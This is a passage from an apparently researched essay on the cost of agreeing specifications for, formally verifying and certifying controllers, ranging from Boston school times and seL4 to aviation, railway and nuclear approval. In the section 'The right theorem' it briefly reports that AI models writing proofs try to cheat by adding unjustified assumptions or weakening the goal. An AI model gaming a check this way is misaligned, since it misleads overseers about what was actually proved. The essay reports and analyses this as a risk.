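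Kidneys have taken longer, and after six years there is still no date for a policy to take effect. Work began in summer 2020, and the public exercise in comparing factors closed in March 2022, according to HRSA's page on kidneys and pancreases. Two rounds of modelling followed. In September 2023 the board told the committees to consider how any proposal would affect the number of donated kidneys that go unused, and a study of whether this effect could be modelled ran from March to November 2024. In July 2025, HRSA's *Modernization in Action* (2025) announced a pause in all new work on continuous distribution so that the network could first deal with organs allocated out of order. The pause still applied in January 2026, according to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026), and HRSA's August update did not mention a restart.

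### Boston's school bells

Boston reached a decision much faster and then withdrew it. According to Campus Safety's *Boston Public Schools to Change Start Times in 2018*, school officials worked for 18 months with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who used hundreds of computers to find better start and end times for the district's 56,000 students. The plan would have raised the share of secondary students starting after 8 a.m. from 27 to over 94 per cent, and cut the share of elementary students finishing after 4 p.m. from 33 to 15 per cent.

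Boston's plan for new school start times would have changed the hours at 84 per cent of the city's 125 schools. *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) reported that officials promised savings to reinvest in classrooms but did not say how much. Parents objected that earlier finishes would leave them paying for after-school care, according to GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017). Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the new times on 22 December 2017. In a letter printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, Chang conceded that the plan disrupted families more than officials had intended.

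Officials had the timetable they asked for, so a proof that it met their targets wouldn't have helped. The main targets counted students with good hours and left out what families would pay to rearrange their days. If 10,000 children had each needed an extra hour of care on 180 days a year, at $5 an hour, their families would have paid $9 million a year. By comparison, the MIT team reported savings of about $5 million a year from rerouting the buses without changing school hours.

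The protest didn't represent everyone. The teachers' union called the withdrawal difficult news for schools that finish after 4:10 p.m. and for families who had welcomed later high school starts. The old timetable was the fallback, so families who already had convenient hours could get it back by refusing the new one.

### What a standard can share

Much of the work for the invented town could serve other towns:

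| Work a standard could share | Work each town has to repeat |
|---|---|
| Definitions of an outage, a warning and a vulnerable customer | Finding the people who fit them |
| Usual limits for hospitals and home medical equipment | Checking local generators and needs |
| A bargaining procedure | Establishing fallbacks and reaching a deal |
| A library of awkward cases | Adding local ones, and reopening the deal |

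Suppose the first town's specification costs £600,000, of which £400,000 is for work that other towns can reuse. If 20 towns split the reusable work equally, each pays £220,000. Adding more towns would lower that figure, but not below the £200,000 each town spends on local work. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* argues that people need to authorise each use of an AI system separately, because their preferences may differ from one use to the next. If so, a standard can list the questions a specification must answer, but each town will still have to answer some of them itself.

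Writing a standard is slow too. The International Organization for Standardization says a standard usually takes about three years. The EU's connection rules for generators took nearly five years to go from the regulators' guidelines in 2011 to law in 2016, and most of the requirements applied only from 2019. Four years for the lung reform therefore seems ordinary. An operator who can work within an existing grid code avoids most of this wait.

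### Can AI shorten the talks?

ARIA funded six teams to work on such questions for up to 18 months from March 2025. ARIA's list of projects includes one at the University of Warwick on combining safety preferences and one at the AI & Democracy Foundation on writing specifications through public deliberation. The Warwick project supported *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), which treats collective consent as a problem in social choice, the theory of how groups combine preferences.

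Research on software suggests how AI could help people state their intentions precisely. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that writes several versions of a program from one request, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which result is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they correctly judged to be right or wrong rose from 40 to 84 per cent. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the method would suit the town. An AI could ask residents whether the controller may cut the same street on Monday and Thursday of one week, which is easier to answer than a question about a formula.

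However, each developer knew what they wanted. If the factory says yes and the households say no, the AI has found a conflict, and more questions may only clarify it without resolving it. Lahiri also stresses that only the user can confirm that a specification is right, and in the town the users are several thousand people who disagree.

AI interviewers could at least reach people who never attend meetings. Human interviewers would need 1,000 hours to spend 20 minutes with every household, which would cost £40,000 at £40 an hour. An AI that did the interviews for almost nothing would save nearly a fifth of the £200,000 local cost.

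Simulated residents could react to thousands of proposed rules overnight. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford had an AI interview about 1,000 people for two hours each, then built a simulation of each person from the transcript. On a standard survey of social attitudes, the simulations matched people's answers 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. That is good enough for finding awkward cases and likely objections, but it is weaker evidence of how someone would react to a power cut they have never experienced.

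The kidney reform shows that faster interviews might save little time. The public exercise in comparing factors took a small part of the six years, and most of the delay came from modelling, a new goal and the dispute over organs allocated out of order. Better analysis might have saved more time. Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025) observe in *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* that policymakers' analytical tools have advanced little since computer simulation arrived in 1995.

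Sceptics have a more basic objection, that finding out faster what people want doesn't secure their consent. To consent, a resident must know the terms and be able to refuse them, and a simulation that predicts a yes can't do this on the resident's behalf. Ammann hopes for specifications that are "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection", but people may reasonably object to a rule nobody asked them about, even if they would have endorsed it.

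Supporters can answer that many industrial specifications involve few parties and existing rules. A company that wants a verified controller for its own food dryer already has a legal limit on moisture and safety rules for its staff, and its engineers might agree on the rest in a few weeks. This is a good answer for most factories. It also applies to a grid controller that saves fuel within today's limits, because nobody has to accept a new risk.

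It doesn't cover the town, where the operator saves money by letting some customers lose power more often. If the operator only wants to remove a safety margin that was there because of doubt about the controller, a proof might show that nobody's risk has increased. If it wants to postpone an upgrade by planning for more power cuts, it needs the town's agreement, and the cost of the controller should include the time and money spent getting it.

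## Producing and checking the proof

Once people have agreed on the specification, engineers have to prove that the controller meets it in the world model. That proof covers the controller's decisions, but the computer that carries them out can introduce errors. The program may not compute what the design requires, the compiler may mistranslate it into machine instructions, or the chip may have a flaw. Engineers can prove each layer correct or list its correctness as an assumption.

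Even rounding can matter, because many verification algorithms treat a neural network's outputs as exact numbers, but computers round them. A yearly competition for verification tools used to allow for rounding by accepting small violations. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that two contradictory answers could then, in principle, both count as correct. The organisers tightened the rule in 2026.

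### A tank with a sticking valve

Suppose a controller keeps the water in a tank near its normal level, and the tank overflows if the water rises 1 metre above that level. Let x be the excess in metres. Each minute there is a 90 per cent chance that the controller halves the excess and a 10 per cent chance that the valve sticks and the excess doubles. The water starts 4 centimetres above normal, and the specification allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that the tank ever overflows.

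A barrier certificate works here as it did for blackouts. B(x) must be at least 1 at an overflow and never rise on average, and its starting value is then the proved limit. Powers of x are natural candidates:

| B(x) | Average after one minute | Starting value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.65x | 4% | Valid, but too weak |
| x² | 0.63x² | 0.16% | Valid, but too weak |
| x³ | 0.91x³ | 0.0064% | Proves the limit |
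| x⁴ | 1.66x⁴ | 0.0003% | Invalid, because it rises |

Checking the third row takes one line of arithmetic:

0.9 × (x/2)³ + 0.1 × (2x)³ = 0.9125x³

The person checking doesn't need to know how anyone came up with x³. Finding it took only a few guesses because the tank has one variable and a simple rule. A grid controller may have thousands of variables and a neural network instead of a simple rule, and nobody knows in advance what form B should take.

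### Proof by hand

The best-known cost figure for a software proof comes from seL4, the operating system core mentioned earlier. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports about 48 lines of proof for every line of code, or 480,000 lines of proof. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein and colleagues, 2014) puts the work at 2.2 person-years for the software and 20.5 for proving it correct, or $362 per line of code in total. The 27 person-years mentioned earlier include later proofs about speed, security and the compiled program. Nine of the 20.5 person-years went into general methods and tools, and the team expected a similar project to cost $127 per line.

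In the larger of the proof's two main stages, 80 per cent of the effort went into invariants, which are facts that stay true whatever the software does. Finding them is much like finding B for the tank. The work uncovered 144 defects in the code, after ordinary use and development had revealed 16.

These costs were high, but careful software is expensive even without a proof. microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post from the seL4 team, reports that a comparable system without a proof had still cost a third to a half as much.

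CompCert, a verified compiler for the C programming language, took three person-years for 42,000 lines of program and proof combined. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons why it was easier to verify than seL4. The specification is short, because the compiled program only has to behave as the original would, and a compiler works in separate stages that people can verify one at a time. A grid controller is probably more like seL4, since its specification is long and its parts affect one another. When researchers stress-tested C compilers in 2011, the bugs they found in CompCert were in an unverified part and in the compiler's model of the hardware.

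DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whether such proofs help on real vehicles. At the start of its HACMS programme, professional hackers took control of a small quadcopter in flight. Engineers then rebuilt its software and ran seL4 on the quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough for two pilots. The hackers got six weeks, the source code and full control of a section of the onboard computer that ran unverified software. They couldn't break out of that section or disrupt the operation of either aircraft. In a flight test, the helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

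The main HACMS proofs covered software security, such as keeping one program from interfering with another, but not how a helicopter responds to wind. HACMS is therefore better evidence for ARIA's newer cybersecurity projects than for a verified dispatch controller.

### A few dollars a line

All these costs date from before AI could write the proofs. More recently, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, verified 16,700 lines of code in SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic software for Windows. Some of the code was already in use and some was experimental. AI agents wrote 125,000 lines of proof, at an estimated average of a few dollars per line of code.

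At $3 a line, that is about $50,000, compared with $6 million at seL4's rate. The comparison overstates AI's savings, because seL4's figure includes salaries, design and tools, while the $3 figure appears to cover only the use of AI. The SymCrypt code is also in Rust, which rules out many of the memory errors that the seL4 team had to exclude by proof.

Early in the project, the SymCrypt team needed about six months to verify one part of one algorithm. By September 2026, an agent could specify, write and verify another whole algorithm in about a week, followed by a few days of human review. The verification tools had also improved, so Ho and colleagues don't estimate how much of the gain came from AI. But on seven hard proofs, Claude Opus 5 was 2.5 times cheaper than the earlier Opus 4.8.

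Benchmarks show equally rapid progress. When VeriContest, a set of short programs from coding competitions, came out in May 2026, the best model proved 13.95 per cent of them correct on its first attempt. By October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues had used Claude Opus 5.5 to prove all 1,325 theorems about its 1,007 problems (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, 2026). The run took 35 hours and cost $1,792, with a median of $1.20 per theorem. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the team's agents could revise each proof and used a different proof language. Still, 71 per cent of the proofs passed their first official check. The team works for a company that develops the verifier.

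AI can also find some of the intermediate facts that took the seL4 team so long. In *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026), generating such facts in advance cost an average of 12 to 17 cents for each condition the AI had to prove.

Larger programs are harder to verify. The system in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) solved up to 100 per cent of problems about single functions, but 60.5 per cent of a benchmark based on whole code repositories. The difficulty varies between repositories, as *RAIN* (2026) reports a success rate of over 90 per cent on one published after the AI model it used was released. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) notes that earlier benchmarks mostly left out programs that run at the same time and share memory. Software that coordinates thousands of batteries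 would probably have to run this way.

### The right theorem

The most impressive evidence of what AI can prove comes from mathematics. In August 2026, OpenAI reported solving ten problems for less than $2,000 each, all of which had seen no progress on their main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If there were nine failures for every solution, each solution would have cost about $20,000, which is still very low for such results.

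In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI. About 45 per cent came with code for Lean, a widely used proof checker, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

But a checked proof is only as useful as the theorem it proves. For about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. Small mistakes in a statement can matter too. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so copying the formula without excluding zero produces a false statement, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

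AI may also change the theorem to make it easier to prove. Ho and colleagues found that models still try to cheat by adding unjustified assumptions or weakening the goal. Dalrymple argued in the interview with ARIA that a proof checker is much harder to fool than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. That's true once the theorem is fixed, but someone still has to check that it is the right theorem.

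Checking a theorem's formal statement can take a lot of reading. In a recent AI proof of a theorem that classifies algebraic structures called finite simple groups, the statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to Xena, no one its writer has met claims to have carefully checked the hardest definitions.

A theorem about a grid controller could be more vulnerable to bad definitions than a theorem in mathematics, because its statement includes the whole world model and the specification. Mathematicians have some protection, since a wrong definition will often make a well-known theorem unprovable. A proof about a grid may still go through when the model contains the wrong transformer rating.

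Checking can also require a powerful computer. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the mathematician behind Xena ran out of memory trying to check it and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that can let a checker accept a false proof, so paying for a second, independently written checker would make sense for a dangerous plant.

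### From images to controllers

Neither the mathematics nor the software proofs involve a neural network controlling a noisy physical process. The networks in the 2026 competition give an idea of the scale that verification tools are attempting:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | Small changes to an image don't change its label |
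| Power-flow predictor | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | Predicted settings stay close to the grid's limits when demand shifts |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 4 | Steering stays close to a simple approximation |
| Small quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | The aircraft stabilises from a given range of states |

The organisers set these problems, and listing one doesn't mean that any tool solved every case of it. The image classifier has 500,000 times as many parameters as the quadrotor controller, but the question about it is much narrower, concerning a single output for one image at a time. For the quadrotor, the tool has to show that the controller's actions keep leading towards stability from every state in the range. The designers replaced the physics of flight with another small neural network to simplify the mathematics for the tools.

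The power-flow predictor is the closest to dispatch, but the verification question about it covers only a single moment and small changes around a demand pattern with a known solution. A dispatch controller makes a sequence of decisions while plants fail and the weather changes, so a proof about it has to cover much more.

The main obstacle is the number of possible states. If a tool split each variable into 100 intervals and checked every combination, at a billion checks a second, it would take about 17 minutes for six variables but more than 3,000 years for ten. Good tools avoid most of this work by calculating limits for large regions and splitting a region only when its limits are too loose, but the number of splits can still grow very quickly. Noise adds to the work because B's average has to include every random outcome. The tank has two outcomes a minute, but ten power plants that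 can each fail or keep running have 1,024.

Ammann's thesis proposes training a second neural network to serve as B, since a closed-form proof for a neural network controlling a grid may be out of reach. This could make the search much easier. But the checker would still have to confirm that B never rises on average in any state, the same kind of problem the competition now poses for controllers with a handful of inputs. The safety filters and checked backups described earlier look more practical for now, because their proofs don't cover the neural network.

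### When the valve gets worse

Controllers and models change, and a proof about the old version may not apply to the new one. Suppose the tank's valve wears out and starts to stick 11 per cent of the time instead of 10. The average of x³ after a minute is now 0.99x³, so the old certificate still works. At 12 per cent it fails, but x to the power of 2.87 works and limits the overflow risk to 0.0097 per cent, just inside the specification. At 13 per cent no power of x works. The tank still meets the specification, with a true overflow risk of about 0.0075 per cent, but someone has to find a more complicated certificate to prove it.

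The seL4 team found that the effort needed to re-verify a change depended less on its size than on how many invariants it affected. Small local optimisations that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. Adding a new type of access permission changed less than 5 per cent of the code, but repairing the proof took a person-year, or 17 per cent of the original effort.

Retraining a neural network can change every parameter at once, so a proof about its internal calculations may need to be redone from scratch. A proof about its outputs may still hold if the original left some slack, as x³ did at 11 per cent, but the tool still has to check the new network. AI should make much of this cheaper. Ho and colleagues report that agents already do much of the tedious work of repairing proofs after code changes. For the tank, an AI could find the new exponent in seconds, but only after someone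 noticed that the valve was sticking more often.

### Who reads the theorem?

As proofs get cheaper, human review makes up a larger share of the total cost. For a hypothetical algorithm with 1,000 lines of code, an AI-written proof at $3 per line of code would cost $3,000, and four days of expert review at $1,000 a day would cost $4,000. Halving the price of the AI would reduce the $7,000 total by only about a fifth.

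Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that people's capacity to verify results, rather than the supply of intelligence, will limit growth across the economy. Their reason is that the cost of automating a task falls as computing improves, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time. They also warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the two can have the same blind spots.

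Formal proof partly answers this argument. A proof checker isn't an AI and doesn't share its blind spots, and nobody has to read the 125,000 lines of proof about SymCrypt. But people do have to read the theorems, the specifications and the list of assumptions, and the argument of Catalini and colleagues still applies to those. The shortage of reviewers could even get worse. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 formal-methods experts worldwide, and many of them presumably learned by writing the kind of proofs that AI now writes. Catalini and colleagues call this loss of training the "Missing Junior Loop".

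AI should keep reducing the cost of writing a verified dispatch controller and of finding and repairing its proofs, but the cost of reviewing its specification and assumptions will probably fall much more slowly. The SymCrypt team could compare its specifications almost line by line with published standards, and other companies can reuse that work because they follow the same standards. No such document describes how a particular grid behaves, so the controller's reviewers will need the grid's operating records and help from the engineers who run it.

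## Getting approval: what aviation, railways and nuclear power pay for assurance

Operators of aircraft, trains and reactors need a regulator or independent assessor to agree that a specification and its assumptions are good enough. Certification means that this outside body accepts that the evidence meets the industry's safety standard. It gives the owner permission to operate but doesn't guarantee safety. The evidence required depends on how much harm a failure could do.

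Many industries express this as a safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. *Looking for needles in haystacks* (Stroud, 2026) gives the example of a continuously running SIL 2 system, which should fail dangerously no more than about once a century. To be 95 per cent sure of that from testing alone, engineers would need to test the system for about 300 years without a dangerous failure. The limit on dangerous failures is 100 times stricter at SIL 4.

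Since nobody can test for that long, the standards mostly prescribe how to develop and check the software. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), an official British study, concluded that the reliability anyone can demonstrate for software is quite modest, and advised against safety cases that need higher reliability than that.

### Aircraft software

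The aviation standard, DO-178C, isn't a law, but Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?* notes that the US regulator, the FAA, accepts it as a way to comply. The standard has five levels, which adacovex's *DO-178C DAL Levels* illustrates with the examples below.

| Level | Effect of a failure | Example | Objectives to meet | What tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Prevents safe flight or landing | Flight controls | 71 | Each condition's separate effect on a decision |
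| B | Large loss of safety margin | Autopilot | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Much more work for the crew | Flight management | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Slightly more work for the crew | Cabin pressure display | 26 | The main requirements |
| E | None | In-flight entertainment | 0 | Nothing |

Some objectives take far more work than others. If a decision depends on ten yes-or-no conditions, two tests can cover both outcomes for level B, but level A requires at least 11 to show that each condition independently affects the outcome. RTI, a software supplier, may therefore understate the difference in effort when it infers that level C takes only modestly less than level A because the two differ by only nine objectives.

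Most published figures for the cost of each level come from companies that sell certification services. AFuzion's *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits*, for example, compares each level with medium-quality commercial software, so it can't separate the cost of satisfying a regulator from the cost of careful engineering, which a sensible aircraft maker would pay for anyway. Some projects in the industry have spent up to seven times as much on verification as on all other development work.

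A supplement called DO-333 lets developers use formal proof in place of some tests. They must justify the method's assumptions and show that it never reports a false property as true. They still have to run some tests on the real hardware.

Airbus was using proofs this way before DO-333 came out in 2011. For some of the A380's software, its engineers proved that small units of code met their requirements instead of testing each unit. They also used the tool Astrée to prove that flight-control programs couldn't fail through errors such as dividing by zero. Airbus needed a certificate either way and could have kept testing, so its choice suggests that the unit proofs were worth their cost. For a developer spending £7 million on verification, replacing a fifth of that work with proofs at half the price would save £700,000.

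Approval under DO-178C covers whether the software meets its requirements, but the requirements can be wrong, as they were for the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The software worked as Boeing had designed it when it pushed the nose down in response to readings from a faulty sensor.

The aerospace industry has also tried to find design errors earlier through virtual integration, in which engineers connect models of an aircraft's systems and check them for conflicts before building anything. *ROI Analysis of the System Architecture Virtual Integration Initiative* (Hansson, Helton and Feiler, 2020) estimated the return on this approach for an aerospace research consortium. In a Software Engineering Institute podcast (SEI, 2018), Feiler put the cost saving at 26.1 per cent. He said an error that costs $10,000 to fix early could cost $3 million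 to $10 million when engineers put the whole system together.

Estimates of future savings from virtual integration depend heavily on their assumptions. In *Estimating Return on Investment for SAVI (a Model-Based Virtual Integration Process)*, Ward and Helton (2011) report a minimum annual return for one airliner of 2 per cent in an early version of the calculation and over 70 per cent in a refined one. Virtual integration also isn't formal proof, although both require precise models. It does address a real problem, since SEI (2023) attributes the US Army's rising airworthiness costs to integration failures that come with greater use of software.

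Neural networks fit DO-178C poorly. Developers have to trace each piece of code to a requirement, but nobody can say which requirement a particular weight in a network serves. Developers also learn little from measuring which statements the tests execute, because a typical network runs the same statements for every input.

Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, issued guidance for machine learning in 2024 and proposed more detailed rules in November 2025. The 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and models that stop learning before they enter service. It doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, which many of the experimental grid controllers use. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA also favours starting with models that no longer change. A company that wants to certify a learned controller with full authority over an aircraft therefore has to work out much of the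 approval process with the regulator as it goes.

### Trains two minutes apart

European railways have long used the software standard EN 50128, which EN 50716 replaced in 2023. EN 50128 recommends formal methods at safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 and 2 and highly recommends them at SIL 3 and 4, where developers must justify using an alternative. Formal proof therefore gets more explicit credit in railway approval than in aviation.

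Paris is the best early example of what a railway can gain. In the 1980s its busiest regional line, RER A, ran trains two and a half minutes apart. A new signalling system called SACEM cut the gap to two minutes, which raised capacity by 25 per cent, from 24 to 30 trains an hour. *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) puts the formal work at 120,000 hours for 9,000 lines of verified code, or about 13 hours a line.

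SACEM was the first French railway system with safety-critical software, and its developers chose formal methods to make their case more credible. The proofs exposed bugs, some dangerous. The transport authority also had the developers check their first proofs with a second technique, the B method, in which engineers refine an abstract specification into a program step by step and prove each step. This check found another 15 to 20 discrepancies, but the developers saved nothing on testing.

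At an assumed €100 an hour, the formal work would cost €12 million today, which is little for a quarter more trains on a crowded line. But the signalling created the extra capacity, and the proof was only part of what persuaded the authority to accept the system. The developers' claim that SACEM had saved Paris from building another line was optimistic, since the city opened Line 14 in 1998 partly to relieve RER A.

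Line 14 runs without drivers, and its engineers used the B method from the start. Jean-Raymond Abrial, who devised the method, later reported that they generated 86,000 lines of code and proved 27,800 statements about them. About 8 per cent of the proofs needed human help, which took roughly seven person-months. The engineers used proof in place of unit tests for that code.

Railways also use proof to verify interlockings, the systems that stop a signaller from setting conflicting routes. A tool checks every reachable combination of signals, points and occupied track against rules such as "no two trains may have a route over the same points". Engineers can reuse most of the rules at other stations, where only the layout differs.

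### Who gains from a clearer specification?

In a rare cost-benefit analysis of formal methods on railways, Belli, Fantechi and colleagues, in *The 4SECURail case study on rigorous standard interface specifications*, looked at the interface between two control centres that pass trains from one to the other. They built about 53 versions of a model of it, fixing ambiguities in the written requirements as they went. They then estimated what such work would be worth to a track owner over 15 years:

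| Yearly amount | First year | Tenth year |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost to the track owner | €80,333 | €161,483 |
| Saving on software | €21,000 | €162,600 |
| Avoided penalties for delays and cancellations | €13,080 | €65,400 |
| Value of passengers' time | €112,520 | €562,600 |

The first two rows give the track owner a net present value of €50,917 and an annual return of 17.9 per cent. With all four rows included, the value to society is €7.07 million, and benefits are 5.05 times the costs. The owner's financial gain is less than 1 per cent of society's, although it would be larger if the owner kept the avoided penalties.

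The owner's gain also depends on two generous assumptions, that suppliers pass on all their savings in lower prices and that formal specifications cut the cost of later changes by 40 per cent. If the cut were 30 per cent, the owner would save €28,800 less each year from the second year on, and a total gain of about €85,000 before discounting would become a loss of about €318,000.

The benefits to society also look fragile. The first-year penalty figure equals the €120 charge for cancelling a train multiplied by the 109 trains that use one of the lines each day, and the figure for later years is five times as much. The calculation therefore seems to assume that formal methods prevent a full day of disruption in the first year and five days in every later year. Yet Belli and colleagues say that ambiguous specifications cause only 0.1 per cent of failures at this interface. If formal methods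 prevented one such day every ten years, the last two rows would together be worth about €12,600 a year instead of €628,000. The project would still roughly break even, but the case for public subsidy would be much weaker.

### Waiting for Darlington

A late disagreement with a regulator can be expensive, as it was at Darlington, a nuclear power station near Toronto. Darlington was the first station in Canada to use software to decide when to shut down a reactor in an emergency. Its two independent shutdown systems had about 26,000 lines of code between them. The owner, Ontario Hydro, had expected computers to save about C$1 million.

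By 1987 the software had been written and extensively tested, but the regulator couldn't review it with confidence. It hired the computer scientist David Parnas, who recommended a rewrite. Ontario Hydro refused, arguing that changing well-tested code would be riskier than keeping it, and in 1989 the two sides agreed on a formal inspection. One team wrote the requirements as mathematical tables, another derived tables from the code, and a third compared them, almost entirely by hand. Craigen and colleagues estimate that the inspection took 35 person-years.

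They put the whole cost of the shutdown computers at C$16 million, a quarter of it for verification. Kelly, in *Parnas Tables*, a talk by an engineer who worked on the inspection, gives much higher figures:

| | Craigen and colleagues | Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | C$4m | About C$18m |
| Interest on the station's debt, per month | C$20m | About C$54m |
| Interest over two to three months | C$40–60m | C$108–162m |

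Craigen and colleagues report that the shutdown software delayed the licence by at least two to three months, and perhaps a year. On either set of figures, even the shorter delay cost at least six times as much as the verification. Parnas noted that the station also had trouble with vibration and bearings, so some of the delay might have happened anyway.

The people involved still disagree about what the money bought. Parnas said reviewers found a major error that earlier tests and reviews had missed. Kelly says that spending more than C$30 million brought "no increase in safety" and that the process left out real issues such as timing and the compiler. Both could be right if the error was unlikely to cause an accident, but the regulator couldn't have known that without a review.

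Under the licence, Ontario Hydro couldn't change the existing software and had to redesign it within a few years. *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) argues that the original cost is a misleading guide to the cost of formal verification, because checking finished software is much harder than designing it for checking. For the new version, the engineers agreed the process with the regulator in advance. They also proved results for ranges of constants, so that small changes wouldn't require new proofs. The regulator then chose one slice of the finished software to examine closely instead of checking everything.

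A ban on changes would be worse for a learned controller, whose value depends partly on retraining it as the grid or factory changes. Delay would cost less than at Darlington, because the existing dispatch method would keep running during the review, but it could still be the largest cost. On the invented grid where the regulator bars unverified controllers, the owner would gain £25 million a year from a verified one. A two-year review would cost about £50 million in lost savings, more than the £30 million for the model, proof and approval.

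### How much evidence is enough?

Sizewell B, a reactor in eastern England, also had a software-based protection system. According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the regulator would not let the operator use the software until the operator had made an acceptable safety case. The plant had a second protection system without computers, so the software was allowed up to one failure in 1,000 emergencies.

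Littlewood and colleagues called the Sizewell result very expensive for such modest reliability. The buyer's independent assessment took about as much effort as the developer's work, whereas the British defence ministry aimed to limit such assessment to perhaps a few per cent of the development budget. For software that costs £10 million to develop, assessment would add about £10 million under the Sizewell approach and £300,000 under a 3 per cent limit.

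Even so, the experts disagreed on whether the evidence was sufficient. The assessors accepted the claim of one failure in 1,000, but others wanted statistical tests with simulated emergencies to be more confident in it. About 3,000 tests without a failure would have given 95 per cent confidence. Littlewood and colleagues found no objective basis for deciding whether that extra confidence was necessary. A company planning to certify a new kind of controller faces the same problem, because it can't estimate the cost of approval until it knows how much evidence the regulator will require.

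Britain's nuclear regulator now expects two kinds of evidence, which its guide *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008) calls production excellence and independent confidence building. Developers must follow standards such as IEC 60880, which covers the most critical software, and a separate team must test and analyse the result. Formal proof counts mainly towards the second kind. Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* reported plans for the largest proof yet with MALPAS, a tool that assessors also used at Sizewell. Hinkley Point C is still under construction, and proof hasn't replaced testing there either. The regulator's inspection report, ONR (2024), describes testing as a significant part of the safety justification.

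### Compelled and voluntary demand

This spending shows that large projects can afford assurance. Kelly puts the cost of building Darlington at C$8 billion or more, so even C$18 million of verification was about 0.2 per cent of the total. At Kelly's lower estimate of C$3.8 million a day, the station's revenue would have repaid that in about five days.

But an owner who can't open without approval will pay for it as long as the price is below the profit from operating. An owner who is free to choose will buy a proof only if

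cost < r × L + G

where r is the reduction in the probability of an accident, L is the part of the loss that the owner would bear, and G is any extra profit that the proof makes possible. Suppose a plant will earn £50 million over its life and a proof costs £10 million. If the plant can't open without the proof, the owner buys it. If the proof is optional, reduces the risk of a £100 million accident by one percentage point and earns nothing extra, it is worth £1 million and the owner declines.

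The history of approval is therefore little evidence of whether companies want proofs for their own sake. *Role, cost, and complexity of software in the real-world* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) argues that the huge cost of past software failures justifies formal verification. That is a good argument for research and perhaps for regulation, but each buyer will ask how much of its own loss a proof would prevent.

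Supporters have a better argument from Airbus and SACEM. In both cases the law required approval, but the company chose to get it through proof. Dalrymple hoped that proof would likewise win approval for AI controllers that regulators would otherwise reject. This would be commercial demand for proofs, although it would exist only because of regulation.

### Chips and clouds

Chip makers are the clearest example of companies using formal proof without a regulator's prompting. In 1994 users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions slightly wrong because a table inside it lacked five entries. Intel estimated that a typical spreadsheet user would see an error once in 27,000 years, but customers were angry, and the company took a $475 million charge to replace chips. Intel then greatly expanded its use of formal verification. For the Core i7 of 2008, its engineers used proof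 as the main check on the part that does arithmetic and dropped much of the usual simulation of that part.

The recall can't be the only reason, because the survey by Craigen and colleagues, published a year before the error came to light, already included Inmos, a chip maker that used formal methods on its hardware. Chips suit proof well because the rules of arithmetic don't change, the design is digital, and the maker can't easily repair a chip after selling it. The maker also sells many copies of the same design, so spending $10 million on verification adds only 10 cents to the cost of each chip if it makes 100 million of them.

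Cloud and internet companies have adopted lighter methods. Huisman, Gurov and Malkis report in *Formal Methods From Academia to Practice* that in 2011 Amazon's cloud division began using TLA+, a language for describing designs precisely. A tool explores the possible sequences of events in a small version of the design. In one database, it found a fault that took at least 35 steps to appear, which ordinary testing would be unlikely to reproduce. Facebook uses a tool, Infer, to look for common bugs in its apps, and Huisman and colleagues attribute this to the huge economic cost of failures.

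Neither TLA+ nor Infer proves that a whole product is correct. TLA+ checks the design, not the code, and Infer looks only for particular kinds of mistake. Amazon also uses automated proof to answer narrow questions about customers' security settings, such as whether a stranger could read a file. It answers about a billion of these questions a day with the same tool, so the cost per answer is tiny.

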